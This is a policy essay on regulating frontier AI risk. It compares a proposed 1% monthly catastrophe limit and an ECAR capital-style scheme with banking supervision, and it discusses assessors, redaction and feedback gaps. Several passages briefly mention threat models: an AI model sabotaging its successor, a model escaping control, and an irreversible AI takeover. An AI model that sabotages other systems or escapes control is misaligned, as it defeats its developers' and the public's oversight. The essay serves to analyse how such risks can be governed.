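Regulators could limit risk directly instead of relying on proxies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that public safety institutes could require developers to prove, in a safety case, that they keep risks below quantified levels, as other high-risk industries must. The AI Futures Project considers such a limit the best regime in principle and gives the example of barring any company from running more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe in a month. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

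The group derives the 1% limit from illustrative estimates. It supposes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed, and about 40% with the limit in place and three leading companies. If three companies each ran an independent 1% monthly risk, the combined chance would be about 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30. A monthly limit that slowed development could therefore permit more total risk, unless the regulator lowered the limit.

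Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the regulator would take a weighted average. Suppose their estimates were 0.2%, 1% and 5% a month. With equal weights, the average is 2.1%, which exceeds the limit. Without the highest estimate, it is 0.6%. Whoever chooses the assessors therefore largely decides the result, and because disasters are rare, a bad choice would take a long time to correct.

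A company could lower its assessed risk by arguing better, withholding evidence or pressing for friendlier assessors. The AI Futures Project expects that pressure, and also worries that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, since bias is hard to prove. But a probability limit can reflect reductions in risk that the other measures miss. A developer that caught its model trying to sabotage a successor could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model, which would not change the developer's training compute or safety share.

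Current assessments fall well short of this. The AI Futures Project notes that a risk report by METR contains no numerical estimate of risk. Redaction is another obstacle. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR listed what was missing, so readers know where they have to trust METR. A company facing penalties over a probability of 1.1% would want to dispute exactly this kind of evidence, and the public could not follow the dispute.

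### What banks have and AI developers lack

Mehta acknowledges where the comparison with banking fails. Capability has no accounting identity like the one that ties a bank's equity to the value of its loans. If an evaluator raises Model X's reach from 0.15 to 0.25, no other figure in the developer's records has to change, so an auditor has nothing to check the new value against.

Unlike banks, AI developers also have no counterparties who continuously reprice their risk. This difference may be smaller than it sounds, because there is little evidence that investors use banks' Pillar 3 reports, although depositors did reassess Silicon Valley Bank's risk within a day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists insurance as one way to price AI risk, but insurers, like everyone else, would have few past disasters on which to base their estimates.

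The most serious gap is that AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can lend to a bank that gets into trouble despite sound ratios, but nobody can do the equivalent for a model that has escaped control. AI capabilities also advance over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years, so supervisors would have less time to notice that a metric was wrong.

Mehta raises an objection to the whole scheme based on these gaps. Its measures are estimates based on other estimates, and the agencies that might run it have shown little interest in enforcement. Ratios, tiers and buffers could therefore make the scheme look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. A developer with an ECAR just below the top tier might seem safe to a minister or a customer, even if the figure reflected one evaluator's guess about reach. Bank ratios rest on far better data and have still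 given false assurance, as Credit Suisse's did four days before its rescue.

Mehta replies that risk-weighted assets are also estimates and have still been useful. To produce an estimate, a developer must write down the assumptions behind it, which outsiders can then review, and the result triggers specific controls. The measures would need calibration at first, and a pilot could prove them wrong. Banking history partly supports this reply. Basel I used five crude weights. Regulators later found faults in the models that replaced them and added the output floor.

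But that improvement depended on feedback. Borrowers default every year, so researchers in Germany could compare banks' estimates with what happened and measure the bias. The improvement also took decades, and Basel II made some of the estimates worse before the later reforms. Parts of Mehta's scheme could improve in the same way, because a developer can log which systems act on a model's output and testers can count how often safeguards fail, but the link between those figures and a catastrophe would remain a guess.

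Mehta's pilot would be a narrower test, in which participants stage events, such as an insider's attempt to smuggle out a developer's internal agent, and measure how quickly the others notice and respond. If the simulated damage spread further than a reach score implied, the exercise might show that the score was too low. It could not establish that a model with twice the ECAR is twice as dangerous, which is the assumption behind the scheme's proportional buffers.
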